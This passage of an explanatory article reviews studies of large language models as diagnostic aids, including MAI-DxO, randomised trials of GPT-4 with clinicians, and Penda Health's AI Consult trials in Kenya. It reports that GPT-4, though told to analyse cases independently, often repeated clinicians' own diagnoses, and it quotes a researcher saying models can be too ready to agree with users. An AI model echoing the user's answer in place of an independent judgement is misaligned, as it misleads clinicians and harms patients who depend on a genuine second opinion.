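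The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), retells an example from the final paper. A patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 without the panel ordered a series of tests for nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It identified scurvy as a possible cause and confirmed it by measuring vitamin C.

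The benchmark also adds up the cost of visits and tests. Each visit costs $300, and consecutive questions count as one visit until the player orders a test. A program matches each test to a US billing code and takes the price from a large health system's 2023 list. Twenty questions followed by a $100 blood test would cost $400, and asking another question after the test would add $300.

The price of tests stands in for all the burdens of testing, including risk and delay. Counting it discourages ordering every available scan, but the total leaves out anything spent after the diagnosis. A doctor who stops early with a wrong answer therefore has a low total, although in practice the patient would come back and need more tests.

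### How the human doctors worked

MAI-DxO's lead over doctors depends heavily on what the doctors could use. In the 2025 preprint, the doctors were 21 British and American generalists with a median of 12 years' experience. They could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues, specialists or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. They attempted about 36 cases each and solved 19.9% of them, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics*. Microsoft reported that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate.

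The final paper's comparison is fairer because its doctors could use textbooks and the internet, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. They solved about 36% of cases, and MAI-DxO solved about 83%, according to 凤凰网. MAI-DxO's lead fell from fourfold to a little more than twofold. The gap is still very large, but the doctors were general physicians, and most of them would have referred these cases to a specialist.

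MAI-DxO's work-ups also cost less than the doctors'. In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 solved 78.6% of cases at $7,850 each when it worked without the panel. With the panel, in a setting that kept costs down, it solved 79.9% at $2,397 each, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. So with a model as strong as o3, the panel's main effect was to avoid unnecessary tests. It improved other models' accuracy more, by an average of 11 percentage points across those the team tried.

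Some of the 83% may reflect memorisation, since many of the cases were published before the models were trained. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases partly to check for this. KSL also reports that MAI-DxO outperformed doctors on cases from a large database of emergency admissions. *SDBench* explains that those cases come from anonymised hospital records and read more like discharge summaries than journal articles.

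### What written cases leave out

In these comparisons, LLMs from 2024 and 2025 reasoned from written facts to the right diagnosis more often than the generalists did. This is hard to reconcile with the common view that AI should recognise patterns and leave the reasoning to doctors. But the LLMs depended on people to supply those facts. In Boston, a nurse chose what to write at triage, and doctors added the rest.

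MAI-DxO chose its own questions, but the gatekeeper answered them accurately, in clinical language, from a complete file. Real patients forget things and misunderstand questions, and getting the facts from them is a separate skill. The invented test results may also be too helpful. Real tests sometimes raise false alarms, but the model that invented these results was given the diagnosis and had to keep them consistent with the case.

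The choice of cases also limits how widely the results apply. The *New England Journal* selects difficult cases that end in a diagnosis, whereas some patients in ordinary practice never get one. Everyone in the Boston study was ill enough to be in hospital. These tests therefore can't measure how often an AI would diagnose a disease in someone who has none, or order a scan for a worried person who needs only reassurance.

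When an AI is tested on real patients' cases, its answers can only be scored against the diagnosis that the record supports. If the treating doctors misdiagnosed a patient and nobody discovered the error, an AI that repeated it would get full marks.

There was also no patient to examine. Arjun Manrai, one of the o1 study's senior authors, told Harvard Magazine that doctors have to listen to patients and interpret X-rays and heart tracings (*AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*). His team is testing models on images and other signals and sees rapid improvement. He still expects AI to work in partnership with physicians, partly because models make mistakes and can be too ready to agree with the user.

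Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are mostly about how quickly a patient needs care, where to send them and what to do at once. These decisions may be more urgent than naming the disease. If a man with chest pain might have a torn aorta, his doctor has to act before anyone knows the final diagnosis. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called Brodeur and colleagues' paper excellent but its press release too optimistic, because the AI had written second opinions and had not made decisions in real time.

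The researchers accept much of this. Adam Rodman, another senior author of the o1 study, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026) that the main finding is that the model works with the messy records of a real emergency department. That is a fair claim about the records. Narang interviewed one of the researchers for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* and concluded that the results do not suggest AI is ready to practise. Brodeur's team calls for trials with real patients, and for studies of doctors working with the AI, which its own experiments did not include.

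Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health AI unit, answers the complaint about ready-made cases by pointing to the step-by-step design. He told KSL that no patient ever came to him with a nice summary. The design removes a large advantage that earlier tests gave to AI. It also showed that GPT-5 and o3, without the panel, sometimes held on to a first impression for too long, according to 凤凰网, a weakness that a complete summary can hide. A 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* also found that LLMs settled on a diagnosis too early when a case was uncertain, according to M3 Global Research.

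That may be less true of newer models. On 70 of the *New England Journal* cases, GPT-4 listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one 72.9% of the time, and o1-preview did so 88.6% of the time. On Microsoft's benchmark, GPT-4o solved 49.3% of cases, and o3, released about a year later, solved 78.6%. Neither study includes a model from the second half of 2026, so both are likely to understate how well AI can now diagnose from a written case. Microsoft has released the benchmark's code, so other researchers can test newer models on it.

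However, higher scores on the same cases would not resolve the objections about real patients. Microsoft's next test addresses some of these objections. The company plans to work with Beth Israel, the hospital where Brodeur and colleagues ran their emergency study, to have MAI-DxO triage patients in the emergency department's waiting rooms.

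## Do clinicians diagnose better with an AI second opinion?

An LLM can outscore doctors on written cases and still be of little use to them. Doctors may not consult it, may ask it the wrong question, or may reject a correct answer. To measure whether an LLM helps, researchers give some doctors an LLM and others only their usual references, then compare their answers. Most of these experiments use written or simulated cases, and their results range from no benefit to a clear benefit.

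### GPT-4 as an extra reference

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues asked 50 doctors, about half of them still in training, to work through up to six written cases in an hour. All had their usual references, and one randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the adjusted difference as 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Doctors with GPT-4 were not significantly faster either, taking 519 seconds per case compared with 565 for those without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

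When the researchers gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92%. The doctors gained almost nothing from a tool that could far outscore them. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations.

### Who goes first?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and scoring in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Their trial was published in 2026, but its 70 clinicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025. The AI was again GPT-4, this time with long instructions that made it work through each case in fixed steps.

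In one group, 43 clinicians first wrote their own answers using references such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The AI gave its own analysis, then a table listing every candidate diagnosis, who had proposed it (the clinician, the AI or both), and the evidence for and against it. The clinicians could discuss any of this with the AI before revising or keeping their answers.

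The other 27 clinicians pasted in the case at the start. They saw the AI's five most likely diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing anything, and could call up the table afterwards.

| Who answers | Goh (median) | Everett (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual references | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors free to use GPT-4 as they like | 76% | – |
| Clinician first, AI second | – | 82% |
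| AI first, clinician second | – | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 87% |

The AI's own score comes from 30 answers, five for each case. Its median was 89.5%, close to the 90% in the paper's summary. Neither group of clinicians did significantly worse than the AI alone, but neither did better, so the trial gives no evidence that adding a clinician improves on its results.

The evidence is stronger for the AI-first group's gain over 75% than for the second-opinion group's. The second-opinion group scored 75% before seeing any AI, and clinicians were randomly assigned to that group or the AI-first group, which scored 85%. The rise from 75% to 82% is between the same clinicians' first and second attempts, and people sometimes improve an answer just by looking at it again.

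A score of 85% means that clinicians earned 85% of the available points, not that they got 85% of the diagnoses right. Of the 19 points for each case, 15 were for naming three plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each. The other 4 were for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts a doctor would act on. On those 4 points, clinicians in the second-opinion group improved in 52 cases after seeing the AI's opinion and got worse in 12. Those points make up about a fifth of the scale but accounted for nearly half of the group's total gain.

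The order made little difference to the overall score. The 3-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), a secondary result that would need repeating. The AI-first group was also faster, taking 631 seconds per case against 688. This difference was statistically significant only when the researchers left out six clinicians who had not followed the instructions.

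The order had a clearer effect on the AI. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but it did not always do so. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The list from the AI's independent analysis included all three of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had seen them, and in only 3% when it had not. A second opinion of this kind is worth less than it seems, because some of the agreement comes from the AI repeating the clinician's answer.

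The system had other faults. It left out the table in 10% of second-opinion cases. In one case, it classified a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) as a fever until a clinician objected.

GPT-4 helped clinicians in this trial but not in the earlier one. Everett and colleagues credit the design, since the cases and scoring were the same and GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. That is plausible, but the clinicians also had more experience with AI, as only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. This time, a member of the research team also showed everyone how to enter a case. Only a trial that randomly assigned doctors to the plain or the structured version could separate these explanations.

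### Counting the harm in a plan

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The cases test patient management as well as diagnosis. In April 2026 the researchers used the benchmark for a randomised study of doctors working with an AI.

One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction after an infusion of a cancer drug and wants to continue the treatment. A good answer, from GPT-5.5, was to withhold the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. A worse one, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was to go ahead with the infusion under precautions.

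For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as a harm, and so does recommending one rated 3 or less. The further the rating is from the middle of the scale, the more severe the potential harm. A mild harm has a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24.

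The score, known as F1, combines two weighted shares. Precision (*P*) is the share of the plan's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate. Recall (*R*) is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if *P* and *R* are both high.

Suppose a case calls for seven actions. If omitted, one could cause severe harm, two could cause moderate harm each and four could cause mild harm each. Their weights add up to 44. A doctor who recommends nothing inappropriate but forgets the four minor actions has a recall of 40/44 and a score of 95%. If the doctor instead forgets only the most important action, recall falls to 20/44 and the score to 62.5%.

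In the study, 101 fully qualified generalists each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked, including AI. Because every doctor worked under all three conditions, differences between doctors could not distort the comparison much.

The doctors' plans scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below those of leading models working alone. Only 72 of the 101 doctors ever messaged the GPT-5.4 assistant, and those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case. The gap in scores was larger between doctors who used AI and those who didn't, but this comparison was not randomized, and AI use may vary with the doctor's skill or the difficulty of the case.

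The chat transcripts show that doctors lost much of the benefit because they often left GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and the assistant, which means that the two had left out different things.

That calculation needs some caution because the scoring favours long lists of recommendations. Across the AI models tested, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors, so adding recommendations usually raises the score. Many of the omissions concerned follow-up and advice to the patient, which a doctor may take for granted and not write down. An LLM also did the grading, and Wu and colleagues found it strict about steps that were implied but not stated. It agreed with physicians about as well as they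 agreed with one another. No patients were involved, so the harm ratings reflect what experts thought could follow from a plan.

### A copilot in the consultation

A written case gives the AI and the doctor the same facts from the start, whereas in a consultation the doctor has to ask for them. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listens to the consultation as it happens, in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

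Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each spoke to 20 simulated patients, whose voices and answers came from GPT-4o. The cases were deliberately difficult. In a random selection of the consultations, an AI assistant transcribed the conversation and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to do. The assistant used GPT-4o, a smaller version of that model, and more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. It received only the conversation, so it could not use a symptom the doctor never asked about.

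At the end of each consultation, the doctors named up to three diagnoses. The correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 2.7 to 22.6 percentage points. The doctor's first choice was correct in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this difference could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds longer.

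The assistant appeared to help most on hard cases. Accuracy rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 in the easiest quarter. But the researchers measured difficulty by how often the study's unassisted doctors got a case wrong, and each case had only about three unassisted attempts. Some cases will have looked hard because those doctors happened to do badly. Other doctors would then do better on those cases even with a useless assistant, and worse on cases that had looked easy by chance. The true pattern is probably less extreme. The same problem affects the finding that the weakest doctors gained most.

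The doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, so the comparison favored the AI more than in the GPT-4 trials. At least one author works for the company that makes the assistant. The study found no significant difference between the assisted doctors and the AI alone. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong answer more often than doctors who did not, though this difference could be due to chance.

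### Advice during or after the doctor's own reasoning

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) also compared giving advice at two different times. The study used 82 published cases of uncommon hormone disorders and an AI called PULSE, which drafts several lists of diagnoses, searches the medical literature for the most likely ones, and then makes its diagnosis.

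PULSE alone put the right diagnosis first in 57.3% of cases. One senior specialist did so in 65.9%, and eight junior specialists averaged 34.6%. Five of the junior specialists then reviewed their diagnoses with PULSE's answer and reached 47.6–56.1%. The other three saw PULSE's answer while first reading the case and reached 45.1–59.8%. Residents, who are at an earlier stage of training, averaged 23.4% unaided. Three residents who saw PULSE's answer from the start reached 48.8–62.2%.

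Average accuracy was about the same whether doctors saw the AI's advice from the start or only after committing to their own diagnosis. Doctors who committed first gave final answers that were right and wrong on much the same cases as PULSE's, with correlations of 0.72–0.88. For the specialists who had the advice from the start, the correlations were 0.29–0.60. These specialists corrected PULSE more often, but also did worse than it more often.

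Huang and colleagues suggest that late advice pulls a doctor towards the AI's answer, while early advice is one more source of ideas. They may be right, but the two groups were made up of different people, with only a handful in each, and the paper does not describe random assignment. The task may also matter, because doctors who receive only the AI's verdict after finishing a case can only accept or reject it.

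### Faster but no more accurate

In September 2026, Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues released a preprint of the ALLIANCE trial, which tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based assistant that European doctors can already buy. It received the CE mark for medical use in March 2025. The trial randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to use either Prof. Valmed or their usual way of looking things up. Each diagnosed three patients with rare rheumatic diseases. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

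Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the share of correct first diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% after physicians consulted the AI tool Prof. Valmed, and from 23.3% to 35.0% after others used ordinary searches. Without a comparison group, the AI would have seemed to add 11 points, which is a good reason to be careful with before-and-after results in other studies. Physicians using the AI were clearly faster, averaging 94 seconds per case compared with 206 for the others.

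The software's own accuracy could explain this result. Working alone, it also put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), so a physician who copied it would have done no better than one with a search engine. Physicians included the right diagnosis in their top three more often with the AI, at 49.2% against 39.2%, but the difference could be due to chance. There were also only three cases, so a single case that was unusually easy or hard for the software would have a large effect on the result.

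Saving nearly two minutes per case is useful if accuracy stays the same. However, the physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, well above their accuracy, as they used the AI, so some may stop looking for the right diagnosis too soon.

An earlier trial by some of the same researchers found nearly the opposite. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), students with an LLM were more accurate than both the LLM alone and students with ordinary resources. They also took much longer than the other students, at 505 seconds per case against 287. Perhaps they used the time to check the AI's suggestions against the case, while the physicians in ALLIANCE used the AI to finish sooner, but the two trials differed in too many ways to tell.

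### The average gain

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies of 498 physicians and found that LLMs improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations. According to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), the updated preprint covers 42 studies up to June 2026 and puts the gain at 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27). If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.22 would lift an average doctor above about 59% of unaided colleagues. This gain is less than half the one Vaccaro and colleagues found for people using generative AI across all fields.

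The narrow confidence interval describes only the average across studies. The benefit varied widely with the specialty and the model, so a hospital can't assume that its own system will deliver a benefit of 0.22. Most of the studies were preprints or simulations. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that other reviews from 2026 found similar average gains but also substantial risks of bias, including a tendency for favourable results to be published more often.

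### Why the results differ

An AI's advice can help a doctor only as far as it adds to what the doctor already knows. The table compares the AI's lead over unaided doctors with how much doctors gained from using the AI. The trials used different measures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Trial | AI's lead when alone (points) | Doctors' gain with AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Goh | 18 | 2 |
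| Everett, clinician first | 12 | 7 |
| Everett, AI first | 12 | 10 |
| ALLIANCE | −2 | −2 |

In ALLIANCE, the model had no lead over clinicians. But even the largest lead in the table produced almost no gain, so a strong model is not enough. GPT-4 did help in another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 doctors decided what to do next for patients in five written cases. It raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review. GPT-5.4, a far newer model, produced only modest gains in the study by Wu and colleagues.

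The interface probably explains part of this. In a plain chat window, the doctor has to decide to ask, think of what to ask, and then add the useful parts of the reply to the plan. Many doctors in Wu and colleagues' study did not ask, and others received good advice but left it out of the plan. The table in the trial by Everett and colleagues shows the clinician each disagreement with the evidence beside it, which makes a good suggestion harder to overlook. So far, however, the evidence for structured interfaces comes mainly from comparing separate trials.

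Training and experience may matter too. Cusacovich and colleagues cite recent evidence that gains depend more on teaching doctors to use AI, or on a workflow built for collaboration, than on access alone. Longer conversations with the AI may not help. In Wu and colleagues' study, doctors who sent more messages did not write better plans, although they may have sent more when a case was difficult.

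The evidence on order gives a reason to keep the doctor's answer from the AI until the AI has produced its own, but it does not show that either should go first. Software could do this without making the doctor wait, by analysing the case in the background and showing the result once the doctor has written down an answer. In the Madrid study, software already generated suggestions in the background for consultations in which the doctor never saw them.

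Finally, some scores reward what LLMs do easily. A model can quickly write a full list of plausible diagnoses, with evidence for each, or a plan that covers every follow-up visit. Doctors who copy from it gain points on scales that count completeness. Results are weaker on the stricter test, where only the first diagnosis counts. There was no gain in ALLIANCE and an uncertain one in Madrid. Everett and colleagues' trial is a partial exception, because its clinicians gained most on the final diagnosis and next steps. An AI second opinion can therefore be better at getting the right disease onto a doctor's list than to the top of it, which is still useful if the doctor then orders the test that confirms the diagnosis.

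## Does an AI second opinion help patients in working clinics?

In the tests of GPT-4 and the Madrid copilot, doctors diagnosed written or simulated patients. Measuring whether an AI second opinion helps real patients is harder, because researchers have to put the AI into a working clinic and then find out how the patients did. The fullest evidence comes from studies of clinicians in Kenya and Nigeria who are not doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, while OECD countries average 3.9. Clinicians there often have no senior colleague to ask, so a second opinion from software might help them more than it would help a doctor in a Boston hospital.

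### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, with more than 1,000 patient visits a day. Clinical officers, who study for three years and then do a one-year internship, see most of the patients. In February 2024 Penda added an LLM tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. Clinicians had to press a button to get its comments on their notes.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, checked this first version, which used GPT-4o. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. Nearly all the advice on managing patients fitted local guidelines, but 115 of the replies (7.8%) included a recommendation that could do harm, most often an unsuitable drug. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully or partly in 67 of those visits, though follow-up found no patient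 whom it had injured. The AI's advice also removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 visits. In 62% of all visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI.

Some of the AI's mistakes came from a lack of local context. It read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air has less oxygen.

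In January 2025 Penda introduced a second version, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. It no longer waits for a request. Whenever a clinician finishes one of the main fields in the record (the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the drugs) and moves on, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o. The instructions that go with it include Kenyan guidelines and details of what Penda's clinics can offer. The answer comes back in about three seconds, in one of three colours:

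- Green means no concern and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can open the comment or ignore it.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. The clinician must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but does not have to follow the advice.

Much of the development work went into timing and thresholds. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda loosened that threshold. Penda added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was coming.

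### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. They gave the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians, who did not know that the study involved AI, rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

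| Part of the visit | Fewer errors with AI | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22–41% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 1–19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% | 14 |

The figures for diagnosis imply that the error rate fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, but they cover only the last seven weeks. In February, when clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it, diagnostic errors were only 6% lower, which could be due to chance.

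The software also ran silently for the comparison group, recording the alerts those clinicians would have seen, so Penda knew that clinicians in the AI group were ignoring alerts. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached people individually and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

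The share of visits in the AI group whose first check triggered a red alert also fell over time, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning from the tool, but they may also have been learning to write notes that were less likely to trigger an alert.

That possibility also matters for the main result, because the physicians judged the care entirely from the notes. If a clinician asks about chest pain but doesn't write down the answer, a reviewer will count the question as missing. AI Consult prompts clinicians for more detail, and by the end of the study, notes averaged about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect better documentation rather than better care. Documentation is unlikely to explain all of it, because the physicians also found fewer wrong drugs and wrong main diagnoses. Clinicians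 with AI also took longer over each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes, against 13.0), and presumably spent some of the extra time on the patient.

The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained a diagnostic error. Pairs of them scored 0.23 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement makes a real difference harder to detect but doesn't create a false one, whereas a shared preference for fuller notes could. GPT-4.1's grades showed a larger benefit than the physicians' grades did, but Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians whose notes an LLM has already checked may score better when an LLM is the judge.

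Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit, but only about 40% answered. In the AI group 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' satisfaction is also an uncertain guide to good care. Those who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to look for care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they came for.

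Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and the AI's advice did not cause the harm in any of them. Two patients died in cases where following the alerts might have helped. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the comparison group and could not see the red alerts. The other was a baby with fever, vomiting and low oxygen, whose clinician had AI Consult. That was early in the rollout, when alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

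OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### What happened to the patients

A more rigorous test of patient outcomes began four days after that rollout ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research.

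The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and two Kenyan family physicians then reviewed each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

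Treatment failed slightly more often with AI (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). But after adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is consistent with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, which can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics with different failure rates. Suppose there are only two clinics, and clinic A's patients are much sicker than clinic B's.

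| Failures (invented figures) | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 18 of 600 (3%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 7 of 700 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

The AI cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but its total number of failures is still higher because most of its patients went to clinic A.

Penda's patients were spread about as unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic had 2% and 13%. The statistical model gives each clinic and each clinician a separate baseline, so it mostly compares clinicians at the same clinic. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal or give failure rates by clinic, but this imbalance is the most likely cause. A few clinicians with many patients and many failures could have a similar effect,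 since they count for more in the raw totals.

The adjusted figure is the better guide and was the trial's main analysis, but it rests on fewer than 200 failures among 103 clinicians and does not establish a benefit. The estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so most clinics would be expected to favour AI too.

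### Better notes and the same prescriptions

The panel of family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Clinicians with AI had 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, 71% for the treatment plan and 68% for completeness, and none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. A press release on the trial is titled *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (NIHR Birmingham BRC, 2026). However, the panel rated what clinicians wrote, and the software let them copy the AI's suggestions into the record.

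Prescribing did not clearly change, though it should have if the decisions themselves had improved much. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, Agweyu and colleagues found that 76% received antibiotics with AI and 79% without it. The panel judged antibiotic use correct in 42% of these patients with AI and 46% without it. Both differences could be due to chance. Clinicians with AI were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition, or to start treatment for high blood pressure. Some of these groups were small, with only 315 patients in the antibiotic comparison, so the trial could have missed a moderate improvement.

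Spending on antibiotics did fall, by about 15 US cents per patient. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have chosen cheaper ones. The LLM cost 4 cents per patient, not including the rest of the software or the staff needed to run it. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

The effect on care may have been small partly because clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49%, mostly so in another 42%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of visits, so in its view clinicians rejected much sound advice.

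Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial gave clinicians no extra incentive to act on alerts, so it measured the tool's effect in ordinary use. A clinic that coached its staff might see a larger effect. The unassisted clinicians may also have performed better than usual, because some had probably already learned from the tool. Penda had offered its staff the first version of AI Consult in 2024, and about half the clinicians at most of these clinics had used the second version until that April. Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side and could talk to each other.

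### Too few failures to count

Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician writes down. In the 2025 study, reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits, but in the trial only one patient in 50 had a treatment failure. The great majority of these errors therefore have no effect that a phone call two weeks later would detect.

This makes an improvement hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If AI instead prevented 16% of failures, the same proportion as the diagnostic errors it prevented in 2025, the rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Detecting that drop would take around 90,000 patients, by a rough calculation from the trial's assumptions. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, gave a figure of about 139,000 in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes'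 to clinicians* (2026).

Hospital admissions and deaths are more important but even rarer. Among the patients analysed, there were 14 in the group with AI and 17 in the group without it, so the effect could be anything from a large benefit to a large harm. The researchers decided against extending the trial to measure these outcomes properly because it would have needed more than 100,000 patients.

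Two weeks is also too short for some of the benefits an AI might bring to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and recommended a heart check, and she heard a whoosh through the stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, and the boy may need surgery. Njeri says that without the alert, she would have sent him home. His cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days, and the visit would have counted as a success in the trial. A two-week follow-up can also miss the harm from untreated high blood pressure, which may not be visible for years.

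Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the AI was safe but did not reduce treatment failure within 14 days, and that any benefit is "probably modest". They note that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms, so "safe" here means that they found no sign of harm. They also note that Penda already had regular audits and feedback, so it may have had less room to improve than a rural public clinic. GPT-4o was not the strongest model available in 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced it. A newer model might give better advice, but the reviewers already approved of more than 90% of the red alerts, so better advice alone may not change much if clinicians follow only part of it.

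### Two notes for each patient in Nigeria
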